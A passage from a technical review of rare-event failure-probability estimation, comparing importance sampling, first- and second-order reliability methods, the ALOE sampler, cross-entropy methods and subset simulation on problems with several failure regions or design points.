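The single tilt did sample the other failures, so this result is weaker support for leaving dominating points out than it seems. Walks that crossed the level and fell back by the last step accounted for 15% to 26% of the failure probability, depending on the step size. The single tilt produced such walks in 0.4% to 1.4% of its draws, or roughly 40 to 140 times per run. Their weights were moderate because they were close to the region the tilt aimed at. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their original argument, in which no draw reaches the neglected part,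 cannot explain this success.

They explain it with a different split of the failure region. In standard normal space, a Gaussian proposal centred at the point a₁ has

mean square = exp(|a₁|²) × (probability that a standard Gaussian centred at −a₁ lands in the failure region)

This is the identity behind the two-sided tail, extended to several inputs. The mean square is as small as P² in the exponential sense only if every failure is at least 2|a₁| from −a₁. The half-space beyond a₁ satisfies this, but so does a good deal of space outside it, which contains almost all the walks that fell back. The failures too close to −a₁ made up at most about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the failure probability. A dominating point can therefore be redundant, even when its failures make up a quarter of the total, because a neighbouring tilt already covers them.

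When the same walk can fail by crossing either an upper or a lower level, the two sides are mirror images with equal rates, so a single tilt toward the upper side gives only about half the failure probability. With the smallest steps, the single tilt gave 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ with a 95% interval of ±7%, while the full mixture of twenty tilts gave 1.93 × 10⁻⁷ ± 12%. The single tilt's estimate was worse but had the narrower interval, as in Beck and Zuev's Lorenz example.

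Bai and colleagues call this a good estimate of the magnitude, and the single tilt meets their definition of weak probabilistic efficiency. But that definition is very lenient toward underestimates. An estimator that always returned 1% of the true failure probability would pass because its relative error is 99%, while one that always returned twice the true value would fail because its error is 100%. The underestimate would be far more dangerous in a safety assessment.

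### When omitting dominating points is reasonable

Bai and colleagues warn that their approach risks underestimating the failure probability. They present the approach as an addition to variance-based criteria for cases where nobody can find all the dominating points. In the sum with two tails, finding the second point is trivial and covering it takes only one more batch of simulations, so there is little reason to omit it, even for a = 1.5.

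The case for omitting dominating points is stronger in high dimensions. Bai and colleagues estimated how often random noise would make a small neural network misclassify a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit. Their search took a week to find the first 100 dominating points, and they stopped it without knowing how many remained. Estimates using 1 to 41 points were practically the same, and they agreed with plain Monte Carlo wherever it was feasible.

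They could safely stop searching because their method finds failure points in order of importance. It finds the point with the smallest rate, removes that point's half-space, and repeats the search in what is left, so any point still missing has a rate at least as large as the last one found. This works because the network is piecewise linear, which lets an exact optimisation method find the minimum at each step. A local search from a few starting points may return a less likely failure first, as happened to the engineer who knew only about overheating, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

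Even an exact ordering of the points doesn't determine how much the remaining ones contribute in total, because many unlikely failures can add up to a substantial probability. For the digit classifier, the points after the first ten contributed about 8% at the highest noise level for which Bai and colleagues reported this breakdown, and less than 4% at the lowest.

### More precise proposals for a single region

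Even where one point dominates, an asymptotically efficient estimator can need more and more draws as failures become rarer. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) analysed Gaussian inputs whose standard deviation √ε shrinks toward zero. They proved that the coefficient of variation of the plain tilt grows like ε^(−1/4), so the number of draws needed for a fixed error grows like ε^(−1/2). The proposal spreads its draws over a depth of about √ε on either side of the failure boundary, but only failures within about ε of the boundary carry substantial weight, so most draws contribute little to the estimate.

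Their first improvement keeps the tilt and adds a control variate. Near the dominating point, they replace the failure boundary with a parabola, for which they can calculate the exact answer, and use the sampling error on that simpler problem to correct the estimate. The second improvement is a new proposal that samples an exponential distribution inward from the parabola, adjusts the spread along the boundary to its curvature, and reserves a small fraction of draws for failures on the other side of the parabola. As the noise approaches zero, the control variate keeps the coefficient of variation bounded, and the new proposal shrinks it to zero. The proofs exclude extreme draws that a run of moderate size is unlikely to contain.

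In a test on a model of water waves with 2,000 random inputs, failure meant that the wave at one point exceeded a set height. For a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴, the coefficient of variation with 10,000 draws was 14% for the plain tilt, 3.9% with the control variate and 0.8% with the new proposal. At a probability near 10⁻⁷, the figures were closer together, at 6.6%, 4.9% and 3.8%. At about 4 × 10⁻⁴, the plain tilt did better than the new proposal, which had become too narrow in some directions and rarely sampled failures far from the parabola.

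All these methods depend on finding the right point. Li and colleagues assume a unique most likely failure. They note that this assumption is hard to verify in high dimensions, and that tilting toward a point that doesn't dominate can give a larger variance than plain Monte Carlo. For the plain tilt, they also require every failure to be at least as far from −a₁ as a₁ is. This distance, 2|a₁|, is the same one that explained the random walk.

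In the wave model, Li and colleagues searched from different starting points and found other local minima of the rate function, all with higher rates than the one they used. They point out that these minima have no effect in the limit of small noise but contribute to the failures when the noise is large.

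## Structures with several design points

Structural engineers often estimate a failure probability without random sampling. They search for the design point, replace the failure boundary there with a plane or a simple curved surface, and calculate the probability from a formula. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) describes these methods, which date from the 1970s and 1980s, as perhaps still the most important results behind modern design codes. If the search finds only one of a structure's several design points, the formula leaves out the others.

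### From a design point to a probability

Papaioannou and Straub (2024) describe the first-order reliability method in *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes*. The method first finds the design point, which is the failure point nearest the origin, at a distance b. It then treats everything on or beyond the plane that touches the failure boundary at this point as failure.

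To find the probability of that half-space, turn the axes so that one of them points from the origin to the design point. This leaves the standard Gaussian density unchanged. The half-space now consists of the points whose first coordinate is at least b, so

P ≈ Φ(−b)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. A distance of 3 gives 1.3 × 10⁻³ and a distance of 4 gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, for any number of inputs.

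The second-order method also allows for a curved boundary. With two inputs, let t be the distance sideways from the design point and κ the curvature, positive if the boundary bends away from the origin. The boundary then lies at a height of about b + κt²/2 instead of b. The Gaussian tail shrinks by a factor of roughly exp(−b × extra height), so the probability at a given t falls from Φ(−b) to about Φ(−b) exp(−bκt²/2). Averaging over t, which is itself standard normal, gives

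P ≈ Φ(−b) / √(1 + bκ)

With more inputs, there is one such square root for each principal direction of curvature.

### Two design points at the same distance

Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, applies these formulas to a textbook example with two inputs:

g = b²/2 − u₁u₂

The system fails when the product of the inputs reaches b²/2, so the inputs must have the same sign. The two failure regions lie in opposite quadrants, each bounded by one branch of a hyperbola. Their design points are (b/√2, b/√2) and (−b/√2, −b/√2), both at distance b from the origin. Each branch bends away from the origin with curvature 1/b at its design point, so the second-order formula gives Φ(−b)/√2 for each region and √2 Φ(−b) in total.

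The failure probability is the integral of the probability density of the product u₁u₂ from b²/2 upward, which is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ for b² = 12. Breitung gives the exact probability as K₀(b²/2)/π, where K₀ is a modified Bessel function, but this expression is the density at the threshold b²/2, and it equals 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ for the same b. Both expressions approach √2 Φ(−b) as b grows, so Breitung's conclusion that the second-order formula is correct in the limit still holds.

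The table compares the approximations with 3.7 × 10⁻⁴:

| Formula | One design point | Both design points |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ (28% too low) | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ (44% too high) |
| Second-order | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ (49% too low) | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ (2% too high) |

If the engineer finds only one of the design points, correcting for curvature gives a worse estimate than approximating the failure boundary with a plane. The plane overstates the size of the region that the engineer found, which partly makes up for the region that the engineer missed. Correcting for curvature removes this overstatement, so the estimate falls further below the true failure probability.

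### Why a search finds one point

A common search method is the HL-RF algorithm, named after Hasofer, Lind, Rackwitz and Fiessler. Barranco-Cicilia, Castro-Prates de Lima and Sudati-Sagrilo (2009), in *Structural Reliability Analysis of Limit State Functions With Multiple Design Points*, give its formula. At the current point u, the algorithm calculates g and its gradient ∇g, which together define a linear approximation to g. It then moves towards the point nearest the origin at which this approximation is zero:

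target = ∇g (∇g·u − g) / |∇g|²

The algorithm may go only part of the way, and it stops when the distance from the origin hardly changes between steps.

In the hyperbola example with b² = 12, a search that starts at (3, 2) and goes half of the way to the target each time reaches (2.42, 2.38) after one step and (2.43, 2.43) after two, then settles at the design point (2.45, 2.45). Starting at (−3, −2) leads to the other design point. A search can't start at the origin, because the gradient there is zero. Each step depends only on g and its gradient at the current point, which in one corner of the plane give no information about the other corner. Barranco-Cicilia and colleagues point out that the algorithm returns one design point with no indication of whether there are more.

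When the design points are at different distances, the size of the error depends on which one the search finds. Barranco-Cicilia and colleagues use a test function from a 1998 paper by Armen Der Kiureghian and T. Dakessian:

g = 5 − u₂ − 0.5(u₁ − 0.1)²

Its design points are at distances 2.91 and 3.09. The exact failure probability is 0.00300. The first-order estimate is 0.00183 with the nearer point alone (an error of 39%), 0.00099 with the farther one alone (67%) and 0.00282 with both (6%). The failure region is a single connected piece above a parabola, but the two parts that contribute most of the probability lie on opposite sides of it, and a search finds only one of them.

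The problem also arises in real designs. Some tall buildings carry a tuned mass damper, a heavy weight on springs that counteracts their sway. In *Reliability of Uncertain Dynamical Systems with Multiple Design Points*, Au, Papadimitriou and Beck (1999) found that structures with such dampers had several design points that contributed significantly to the failure probability. They used all of these points to build a proposal for importance sampling. This corrects the errors of the formulas, but it still requires a search to find the points.

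### Raising the limit state function around each point

The 1998 paper also proposed a way to find further design points. Each time a search finds one, the engineer adds a smooth bulge to g around it, so that nearby failures count as safe, and searches again. The bulge has a radius of γb, where b is the design point's distance from the origin and γ is a fraction the engineer chooses. After the last search, the engineer returns to the original g and combines the half-spaces at all the design points.

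Trần and Staat (2014), in *Uncertain Multimode Failure and Limit Analysis of Shells*, tested the method on a frame made of three plates, two upright and one across the top. The random inputs were a horizontal load, a vertical load and the strength of the material. The frame can collapse by swaying sideways, by bending of the top plate, or by a combination of the two. With γ = 0.4, the first three searches found a design point for each:

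| Search | Type of collapse | Distance b | First-order probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sideways sway | 3.083 | 1.02 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | combined | 3.240 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | bending of the top plate | 3.461 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

The three probabilities add up to 1.89 × 10⁻³, but the same loads can cause more than one type of collapse. Allowing for the overlaps between pairs, Trần and Staat put the probability of collapse between 1.40 × 10⁻³ and 1.43 × 10⁻³. Using only the first design point would have underestimated it by about 28%, and using only the third by about 81%.

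These figures don't include the effect of curvature. The second-order formula raises the probability of the combined collapse from 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻³, which is slightly higher than the probability of sideways sway. So the nearest design point doesn't always belong to the most probable type of failure.

### When to stop searching

A bulge creates new local minima of distance where the altered boundary rejoins the original one, but these are not real design points. The fourth search on the frame ended 1.218 from the first design point, just inside the 1.233 radius of the bulge there. Trần and Staat added another bulge where the fourth search ended, and the fifth search ended inside two of the earlier bulges. They then stopped and assumed that the frame had only three design points.

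This stopping rule relies on what Trần and Staat call "practical experience" that searches usually end at a false point only if no real one remains. The hyperbola example shows that this isn't guaranteed. A bulge with γ = 0.4 around (2.45, 2.45) creates false minima on the same branch, at a distance of just under 4 from the origin. A search that starts on that branch and moves along it in small steps will end at one of them, even though the design point in the opposite corner is nearer the origin.

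The bulge can also be too large or too small. The design points for sideways sway and combined collapse are only 1.54 apart, so with γ = 0.6, the bulge around the first would have a radius of 1.85 and cover the second. A smaller bulge avoids this but leaves more of the original failure region around it, which the next search may find again.

Barranco-Cicilia and colleagues replace the bulges with a random search that excludes a sphere around each point already found, and they refine each result with the HL-RF algorithm. Based on "limited experience", they recommend a sphere radius between 1 and 3. On a similar frame with seven random inputs, they used a radius of 1 and 100 trial points per search. This found all three design points and gave a first-order probability of 0.00464, compared with 0.00478 from plain Monte Carlo. The two nearest design points were about 1.6 apart, so a radius of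 3, which had worked for the parabola, would have excluded one of them from the random search.

Another check, OpenTURNS's *Strong Maximum Test*, samples points on a sphere that reaches slightly beyond the known design point. A failure outside the half-space at that design point suggests that there is another. In the hyperbola example, the missed region covers 9.5% of a circle whose radius is 10% larger than b, so 30 random points on the circle would reveal it with 95% probability. But with 20 inputs and a flat boundary at distance b, the missed region would cover only about six billionths of the corresponding sphere.

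### When the failure regions are known

In some problems, the engineer can write down every failure region before sampling. Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2018), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, studied an electricity grid with random supply and demand. The grid fails if the difference in electrical phase between any two connected nodes exceeds a limit. In a linear model with Gaussian inputs, each way to exceed a limit corresponds to a half-space with probability Φ(−b), where b is the distance from the mean to the half-space in standard normal coordinates.

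Let there be J half-spaces with probabilities P₁ to P_J, and let U be their sum. U overstates the failure probability P if the half-spaces overlap, since it counts some failures more than once. The sampler ALOE, short for "At Least One rare Event", estimates the correction:

1. Choose a half-space at random, with probability Pⱼ/U for half-space j.
2. Draw an input from the original distribution, restricted to that half-space.
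3. Count the number S of half-spaces that contain the input.
4. Repeat N times and average U/S.

An input that lies in S half-spaces can be drawn from any of them, so the proposal density there is S/U times the original density. The input's weight is therefore U/S, and the average of the weights is an unbiased estimate of P. Every draw is a failure, so S is between 1 and J, and the estimate always lies between U/J and U.

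The error bound takes one line. No weight exceeds U, so the mean square of a weight is at most U times its mean, or UP. Subtracting P² leaves a variance of at most P(U − P) for one draw, and the coefficient of variation of the estimate is at most

√((U/P − 1)/N)

If the half-spaces hardly overlap, U/P is close to 1 and the error is tiny. Owen and colleagues also prove that the error is at most √((J + 1/J − 2)/(4N)), however the half-spaces overlap.

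One test of ALOE used 10,000 draws on a model of the Polish grid at its winter peak, with 326 random inputs and 5,772 half-spaces. For the loosest phase limit, the failure probability was 3.7 × 10⁻²³ with an estimated error of 0.24%. The general bound allows an error of up to 38% for a problem of this size. This case was easier than its size suggests because the most likely half-space alone had a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻²³.

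A model of a large part of the European grid, with 7,936 half-spaces, was a harder test for ALOE. For the strictest limit, the most likely half-space had a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻³ and the sum U was 4.1 × 10⁻³. ALOE estimated the failure probability at 2.9 × 10⁻³, with an error of 0.35%. Using only the nearest design point would therefore have missed 38% of the failure probability.

For the loosest limit on the European grid, ALOE's reported error was exactly zero. It drew 9,408 inputs from one half-space and 592 from another, and no input lay in more than one half-space. Every weight was therefore U, so the estimate was U and the sample variance was zero. The true variance may be slightly above zero, because the run may have missed overlaps between half-spaces. By the rule of three, up to about 3 in 10,000 draws could fall in such overlaps. If that many did, and each lay in two half-spaces,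 the estimate would be only 0.015% too high. The estimate is therefore almost exactly right, unlike those with small reported errors in the two-sided tail.

Owen and colleagues also compared ALOE with directional sampling, which draws random lines through the origin and calculates the failure probability along each. Directional sampling was far more accurate on a problem with two inputs. But on 200 problems with 20 to 500 inputs, few lines came near the important failures. Most of the directional sampling estimates were below the probability of the single most likely half-space, in one case by a factor of more than 10³⁰.

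ALOE can also improve on the first-order method when the failure boundary is curved. In the hyperbola example with b² = 12, the half-spaces at the two design points don't overlap, so ALOE by itself would give their exact total probability, 5.3 × 10⁻⁴, with zero variance. This is 44% more than the true failure probability. Evaluating g for every draw and giving the safe draws a weight of zero corrects the overestimate. About 70% of the draws are real failures, so 10,000 draws estimate the correct value, 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, with an error of about 0.7%.

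This works because the two half-spaces together contain every failure, which is also the condition that dominating points have to meet. The parabola's boundary bends towards the origin, so some failures lie outside both half-spaces. These failures make up about 6% of the failure probability, and sampling only from the two half-spaces would never include them.

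## The cross-entropy method on a problem with three failure regions

The cross-entropy method can be run without the complete list of failure regions that ALOE needs or the separate search for each design point that the first-order method needs. It starts with draws from the original distribution and, over several rounds, uses the draws nearest to failure to move the proposal toward the failure region. Each new proposal depends on draws from the previous one, so a region that disappears from the draws rarely comes back.

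### How the method learns a proposal

The user chooses a family of proposals, such as all Gaussians, and the method looks for the member closest to the ideal density q*. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q*/q) over failures. Since q* is fixed, minimising the divergence means maximising the average of log q(x) over failures. For Gaussians, the best mean and covariance are those of the failures.

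At first there are usually no failures to average over, so the method works through a series of easier thresholds. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, give these steps, written here in terms of the limit state function g:

1. Draw N inputs from the current proposal (at first, f itself) and calculate g for each.
2. Set the threshold so that a chosen fraction of the draws, typically 1% to 10%, have g at or below it. If this threshold would be negative, use zero.
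3. Keep those draws and give each the weight f/q.
4. Choose the member of the family that maximises the weighted average of log q over the draws kept.
5. Repeat until the threshold is zero, then draw a new sample from the final proposal and calculate the usual importance sampling estimate.

In one example, a network has five links of random length, and the system fails if the shortest route through it is longer than 2. The cross-entropy method reached that length after five rounds of 1,000 draws. Another 100,000 draws gave a failure probability of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with an error of 3%. Plain Monte Carlo needed 100 million draws for the same accuracy.

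In principle, minimising this divergence protects against missed regions. If q is nearly zero where q* is not, log(q*/q) is huge there, and so is the divergence. But the method estimates the average from its own draws, so a region without draws contributes nothing to the estimate.

### One Gaussian for two failure regions

The cross-entropy method can have two outcomes on the electronic component from the two-sided tail example, which fails above 4 or below −3.6. Suppose first that the component's safety margin g shrinks steadily in both directions, so g = min(4 − x, x + 3.6). The lowest tenth of g values then includes both hot and cold draws from the start. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* that the best-fitting Gaussian has the mean and covariance of the whole failure set. Here its mean is −2.5, which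 is a safe temperature, and its standard deviation is 3.0. With one input, this proposal works even though it is centred between the failure regions and wastes many of its draws. About 37% of the draws are failures, and 10,000 draws estimate the failure probability with an error of about 4%.

Suppose the cold failure is abrupt, because a lubricant freezes at −3.6. Above that temperature g is 4 − x, and below it g is −1. The failure region and its probability are the same as before. But when we take 1,000 draws from f, the 100 with the lowest g are now usually the 100 hottest. The Gaussian fitted to them has a mean of 1.75 and a standard deviation of 0.41, so the cold limit is 13 standard deviations below the mean. The next rounds raise the temperature threshold from 1.28 to 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 and 4. The last proposal produces failures in about 85% of its draws, but it gives an estimate near 3.2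 × 10⁻⁵, and the true value is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴.

About 15% of runs have a cold failure among the first 1,000 draws. One such failure widens the fitted Gaussian to a standard deviation of 0.69, but the cold limit is still 7.7 standard deviations from the mean, so the next round will almost certainly draw no cold failures. The weights f/q would correct for this if a cold failure were drawn again. *Tempered, Anti-trunctated, Multiple Importance Sampling* (2022) describes the same process in adaptive importance sampling generally, where the rest of the space is "eliminated forever" once the proposal concentrates around one point.

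The value of g at temperatures where the component is still safe decided the outcome, although that value has no effect on the failure probability.

### A smooth threshold

The standard method discards 90% or more of its draws in each round. The improved cross-entropy method, which Papaioannou, Geyer and Straub published in 2019, uses all of them. It replaces the hard threshold with the factor Φ(−g/σ). This factor is close to 1 for clear failures, equals ½ at the failure boundary, and gets smaller as draws get safer. As σ approaches zero, the factor turns into the indicator I(x).

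In each round, the method picks the next σ so that the weights Φ(−g/σ)f/q have a chosen coefficient of variation. Gao and Karniadakis (2025) aim for 4 in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*. Keeping the best 6% of draws with equal weights would give the same coefficient, so the smooth version can be as selective as the hard one. The smooth version doesn't help in the freezing example, because the coldest safe draws have the largest g and therefore the smallest Φ(−g/σ).

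The method stops when the coefficient of variation of I/Φ(−g/σ) over the current draws falls below a limit. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) describes this rule, and Gao and Karniadakis set the limit at 1.5. Among failures the ratio is between 1 and 2, so the rule mostly requires about three in ten draws to be failures. A proposal that no longer covers one region but is concentrated on another easily meets this requirement.

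Kinnear and DiazDelaO compare such methods to optimisation algorithms that get stuck in local optima. Their method, niching importance sampling, explores the failure region before it fits any proposal.

### Mixtures and the number of components

A mixture of K simple distributions can put one component on each failure region. Expectation–maximisation refits the mixture by alternating between two steps. The first calculates, for each draw, the probability that each component produced it. The second refits each component to the draws, weighting each draw by the probability that the component produced it.

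When there are too few components, one of them has to cover two regions, but adding too many leaves only a few draws for fitting each one. Gao and Karniadakis tested the improved method on a system with four failure modes, two of which held most of the probability. At the smallest failure probability they tested, the average estimate was off by 3.7% with two components and by 58% with four.

Several papers choose K automatically. *Cross entropy-based importance sampling using Gaussian densities revisited* (Geyer, Papaioannou and Straub, 2019) counts the clusters among the draws. *Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023) uses the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Gao and Karniadakis start with 20 components and add a penalty that lowers the weight of any component whose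 log weight is below the weighted average. Components whose weight reaches zero are removed.

All three approaches count only the regions that the draws have already reached. The penalty may even work against a region found late, because its component starts with a small weight. *Initializing adaptive importance sampling with Markov chains* (2013) gives an example with four equal peaks. The mixture found only three of them in 1 of 100 runs with two inputs and in 8 of 100 runs with ten. In those runs the result was off by 25%, and the algorithm could not detect the error.

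Mixtures can also fail on regions they do find if their components become too narrow. For the single region X > 4, the best-fitting Gaussian has a variance of 0.047. When the proposal's variance is below ½, the true variance of the estimate is infinite, because the proposal's tail is much thinner than that of f. Lorek and colleagues prove that the estimate's variance is finite if every component's covariance is greater than half the original covariance. In their test on |X| > 4 with 20 components, an unconstrained mixture gave an estimate of zero, while a constrained one gave 6.34 × 10⁻⁵, against a true value of 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. But finite variance doesn't guarantee that the proposal covers every failure region. The engineer's Gaussian at the hot limit had a variance of 1, so it met this condition, and its estimate was still 83% too low.

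### Three design points, one of them hidden

Gao and Karniadakis tested their method, Safe-ICE, on a problem with two inputs and the limit state function

g = min{ z − 1 − u₂ + exp(−u₁²/10) + (u₁/5)⁴, z²/2 − u₁u₂ }

The first expression describes failures at large u₂, with a design point at (0, z). The second is Breitung's hyperbola with b = z, which adds one design point in the upper right and one in the lower left. All three are at distance z from the origin. The top and upper-right regions overlap, so a simulation that finds one can spread to the other, but the lower-left region is separate.

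Raising z from 3 to 4.5 makes failures rarer and the lower-left region harder to find. For z = 4.5, g is 4.5 at the origin. Along the diagonal toward the lower-left region, it rises to about 6.2 at distance 2.8 from the origin, then falls to zero at distance 4.5. Draws on the way to this region therefore look safer than the origin. For z = 3, g peaks at about 3.8, only 1.2 from the origin. About 28 of 1,000 draws from the original distribution are then far enough into the lower-left corner for the second expression to be below z, the value of g at the origin. For z = 4.5, the expected number is 0.3.

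The comparison used 1,000 draws per round and 50 runs of each method, with plain Monte Carlo on 10⁸ draws as the reference. The table gives the relative error of the average estimate, with the coefficient of variation across runs in brackets. The second and third columns come from numerical integration over the failure regions.

| z | Failure probability | Share in lower-left region | Improved method, K = 3 | Improved method, K = 6 | Safe-ICE |
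|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 27% | 2.4% (61%) | 6.4% (20%) | 0.3% (5%) |
| 3.5 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 26% | 15% (32%) | 16% (14%) | 1.0% (6%) |
| 4.0 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 25% | 23% (18%) | 27% (19%) | 3.8% (10%) |
| 4.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 23% | 24% (7%) | 31% (32%) | 8.4% (15%) |

With three components, the error at z = 4.5 almost equals the share of the lower-left region, so nearly every run must have missed that region. The coefficient of variation fell from 61% to 7% as the average estimate got worse. Judged by its repeatability, the method would have seemed most trustworthy at z = 4.5, where the average estimate was about 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵.

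Runs with six components did worse than runs with three, even though the problem has only three design points. Their error of 31% is more than the lower-left region can account for, so they must also have underestimated the probability of the other two regions.

### What the heavy tail adds

In these tests, the improved method used components that describe an input by its direction and distance from the origin. The directions cluster around a preferred one, and the distances follow a Nakagami distribution, whose tail is as thin as a Gaussian's. Safe-ICE gives each component a second distance distribution, the inverse Nakagami, whose tail falls off only as a power of the distance. In the first round, all draws take their distances from this heavy-tailed distribution. Its share of the draws then falls to nearly zero as σ shrinks, so the final proposal is close to a light-tailed mixture.

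The heavy-tailed distribution makes distant draws much more common in the first round. With two inputs, a standard Gaussian draw has a 0.004% chance of landing more than 4.5 from the origin. If the heavy-tailed distribution starts from the Gaussian's average distance, as the paper's formula suggests, the chance is 1.7%. With directions spread evenly, about 2 of the first 1,000 draws then land in the lower-left failure region, compared with 0.002 from the Gaussian. These draws are already beyond the peak in g, so the method doesn't have to climb over it. Safe-ICE also needed 2.2 rounds on average at z = 4.5, compared with 3.7 and 5.0 for the improved method, which gave it fewer chances to lose the region again.

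Even with the heavy tail, the method sometimes missed the lower-left region. If all of its error at z = 4.5 comes from runs that missed this region completely, about a third of the runs did so. This would produce a coefficient of variation of at least 12%, close to the 15% that Gao and Karniadakis measured. The same calculation for z = 4 gives about one run in six. The heavy tail therefore made the omission much less common, and anyone who repeats the run can now detect it from the variation between estimates.

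Safe-ICE did better when g fell steadily toward both regions. In a problem with two opposite half-spaces at distance 6.5, where the failure probability is 8 × 10⁻¹¹, its average error was 0.01%, while the improved method was off by 23% with either two or five components. In a heat conduction problem with ten inputs, Safe-ICE estimated 4.72 × 10⁻⁷, compared with a reference value of 4.69 × 10⁻⁷. The reference value came from 50 runs of subset simulation, which can also miss failure regions, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a match with plain Monte Carlo.

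### Narrow regions and many inputs

Both distance distributions in a component share the same directions, so the heavy tail changes only how far a draw goes. Once no component points toward a region, longer distances hardly help. A narrow region is easy to miss even in the first round. Suppose a problem has two inputs and a failure region that starts at distance 4.5 from the origin and spans one degree as seen from there. The heavy-tailed distribution reaches that region about once in 22,000 draws, so a round of 1,000 draws would miss it about 95% of the time.

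With many inputs, nearly all draws from f are about the same distance from the origin, and failures differ from safe inputs mainly in direction. Gao and Karniadakis make the heavy tail thinner as the number of inputs grows, because otherwise most draws would land too far out to carry useful weight. They acknowledge that the thinner tail offers little benefit. In their tests on the two half-spaces, which went up to 20 inputs, Safe-ICE remained accurate.

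On a problem with 40 inputs and a failure probability of 3.15 × 10⁻⁵, Lorek and colleagues got an estimate of 9 × 10⁻²⁴ from Safe-ICE and 3.40 × 10⁻⁵ from their own method. They ran Safe-ICE using a third party's code, so the implementation may explain part of its error. In its early rounds, their own method leaves out the weights f/q, so every draw it keeps counts equally and improbable draws still influence the fit. On a test function with three peaks, the method placed components on all three, while 1,000 gradient searches from random starting points split almost evenly between two peaks and never reached the third. Lorek and colleagues warn that their mixture may miss regions or fit narrow ones poorly.

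*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) adds a term that pushes components apart, and doesn't require the number of failure regions in advance. The term should stop several components from settling on the same region. But a component that moves away from the others still relies on g to reach a new region, and in the three-region problem g leads away from the missing one.

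## Subset simulation when the failure region splits apart

Subset simulation also approaches failure through a series of easier thresholds, but it keeps the samples nearest to failure and grows a new population from them with Markov chains instead of fitting a proposal. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced it in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001), and it became one of the most widely used methods in structural reliability. Like the cross-entropy method, it can lose a failure region on the way. The loss may hardly affect the estimate or may make it a hundred times too low, depending on how the regions shrink between thresholds.

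### A product of larger probabilities

Choose thresholds c₁ > c₂ > … > 0 for the limit state function. Every input with g ≤ c₂ also has g ≤ c₁, so the sets are nested and the failure probability is a product:

P = P(g ≤ c₁) × P(g ≤ c₂ given g ≤ c₁) × … × P(g ≤ 0 given g ≤ the last threshold)

Each factor can be around 10%, which a few hundred samples can estimate. The method chooses the thresholds as it goes:

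1. Draw N inputs from f and calculate g for each.
2. Set the threshold so that a fixed fraction of the samples have g at or below it. *Rare Event Simulation in Finite-Infinite Dimensional Space* gives 0.1 as the conventional fraction.
3. Use those samples as seeds. From each seed, run a Markov chain that stays at or below the threshold, until there are N samples again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the samples are failures. The estimate is 0.1 for each threshold used, multiplied together, times the fraction of failures in the last population.

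Subset simulation usually generates its chains with the modified Metropolis algorithm, which proposes a small change to each input separately and accepts or rejects it according to that input's density. The algorithm then calculates g once for the resulting point. If g is above the threshold, the chain stays where it was. The seeds already follow the right distribution, so the chains need no warm-up. But samples from a Markov chain are not independent, as *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) points out.

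For P = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and N = 500, a run needs four thresholds and then finds about 32% failures, since 0.1⁴ × 0.32 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. This takes 2,300 evaluations of g. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, give the usual formula for the coefficient of variation, in which each factor p contributes

(1 − p)(1 + γ)/(Np)

to its square. The term γ allows for correlation within the chains. With independent samples it would be zero, and the run's coefficient of variation would be 28%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 410,000 draws for the same accuracy.

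Breitung checked whether such figures give sensible confidence intervals by running subset simulation 500 times on his hyperbola example, which has two opposite failure regions. The estimates were strongly skewed, but their logarithms were close to normally distributed, so he recommends calculating intervals on the logarithmic scale.

### Why a lost region stays lost

A Markov chain is ergodic if it eventually visits every part of its target distribution in the right proportions. The chains in subset simulation may be ergodic, but each one takes only about ten steps, which is too few to reach those proportions.

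Breitung's example with four failure regions shows why. Its limit state function is

g = b²/2 − |u₁u₂|

so the system fails when the product of the inputs is large in either direction, and there is one failure region in each quadrant. With b² = 24, the product has to reach 12, and the design points are at (±3.46, ±3.46). At the first threshold, the product only has to reach about 1.6. A chain at (1.26, 1.26) can then cross into the next quadrant by changing one input by 2.5, which is a large step but not a hopeless one if the steps have a standard deviation of 1. Near a design point, the change has to be 6.9, and a chain proposes one that large about twice in a trillion steps.

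From then on, the seeds in each region can come only from samples already in that region. The number of seeds in each region varies by chance from one threshold to the next, and if it falls to zero, the algorithm never samples that region again.

Breitung ran subset simulation 50 times on this function, with 500 samples per threshold. His plots use b² = 30, which gives a failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. One run found a single region, 11 found two, 29 found three and 9 found all four. He concluded that the method might systematically underestimate the failure probability, and that combining several runs would not remove the bias.

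### Four equal regions: the estimate survives

The runs found 146 of a possible 200 regions. Subset simulation multiplies ratios, so a region lost halfway has already contributed to the earlier ratios. The average estimate therefore need not be 27% too low, as it would be if each missing region dropped out of the total, as it does in importance sampling.

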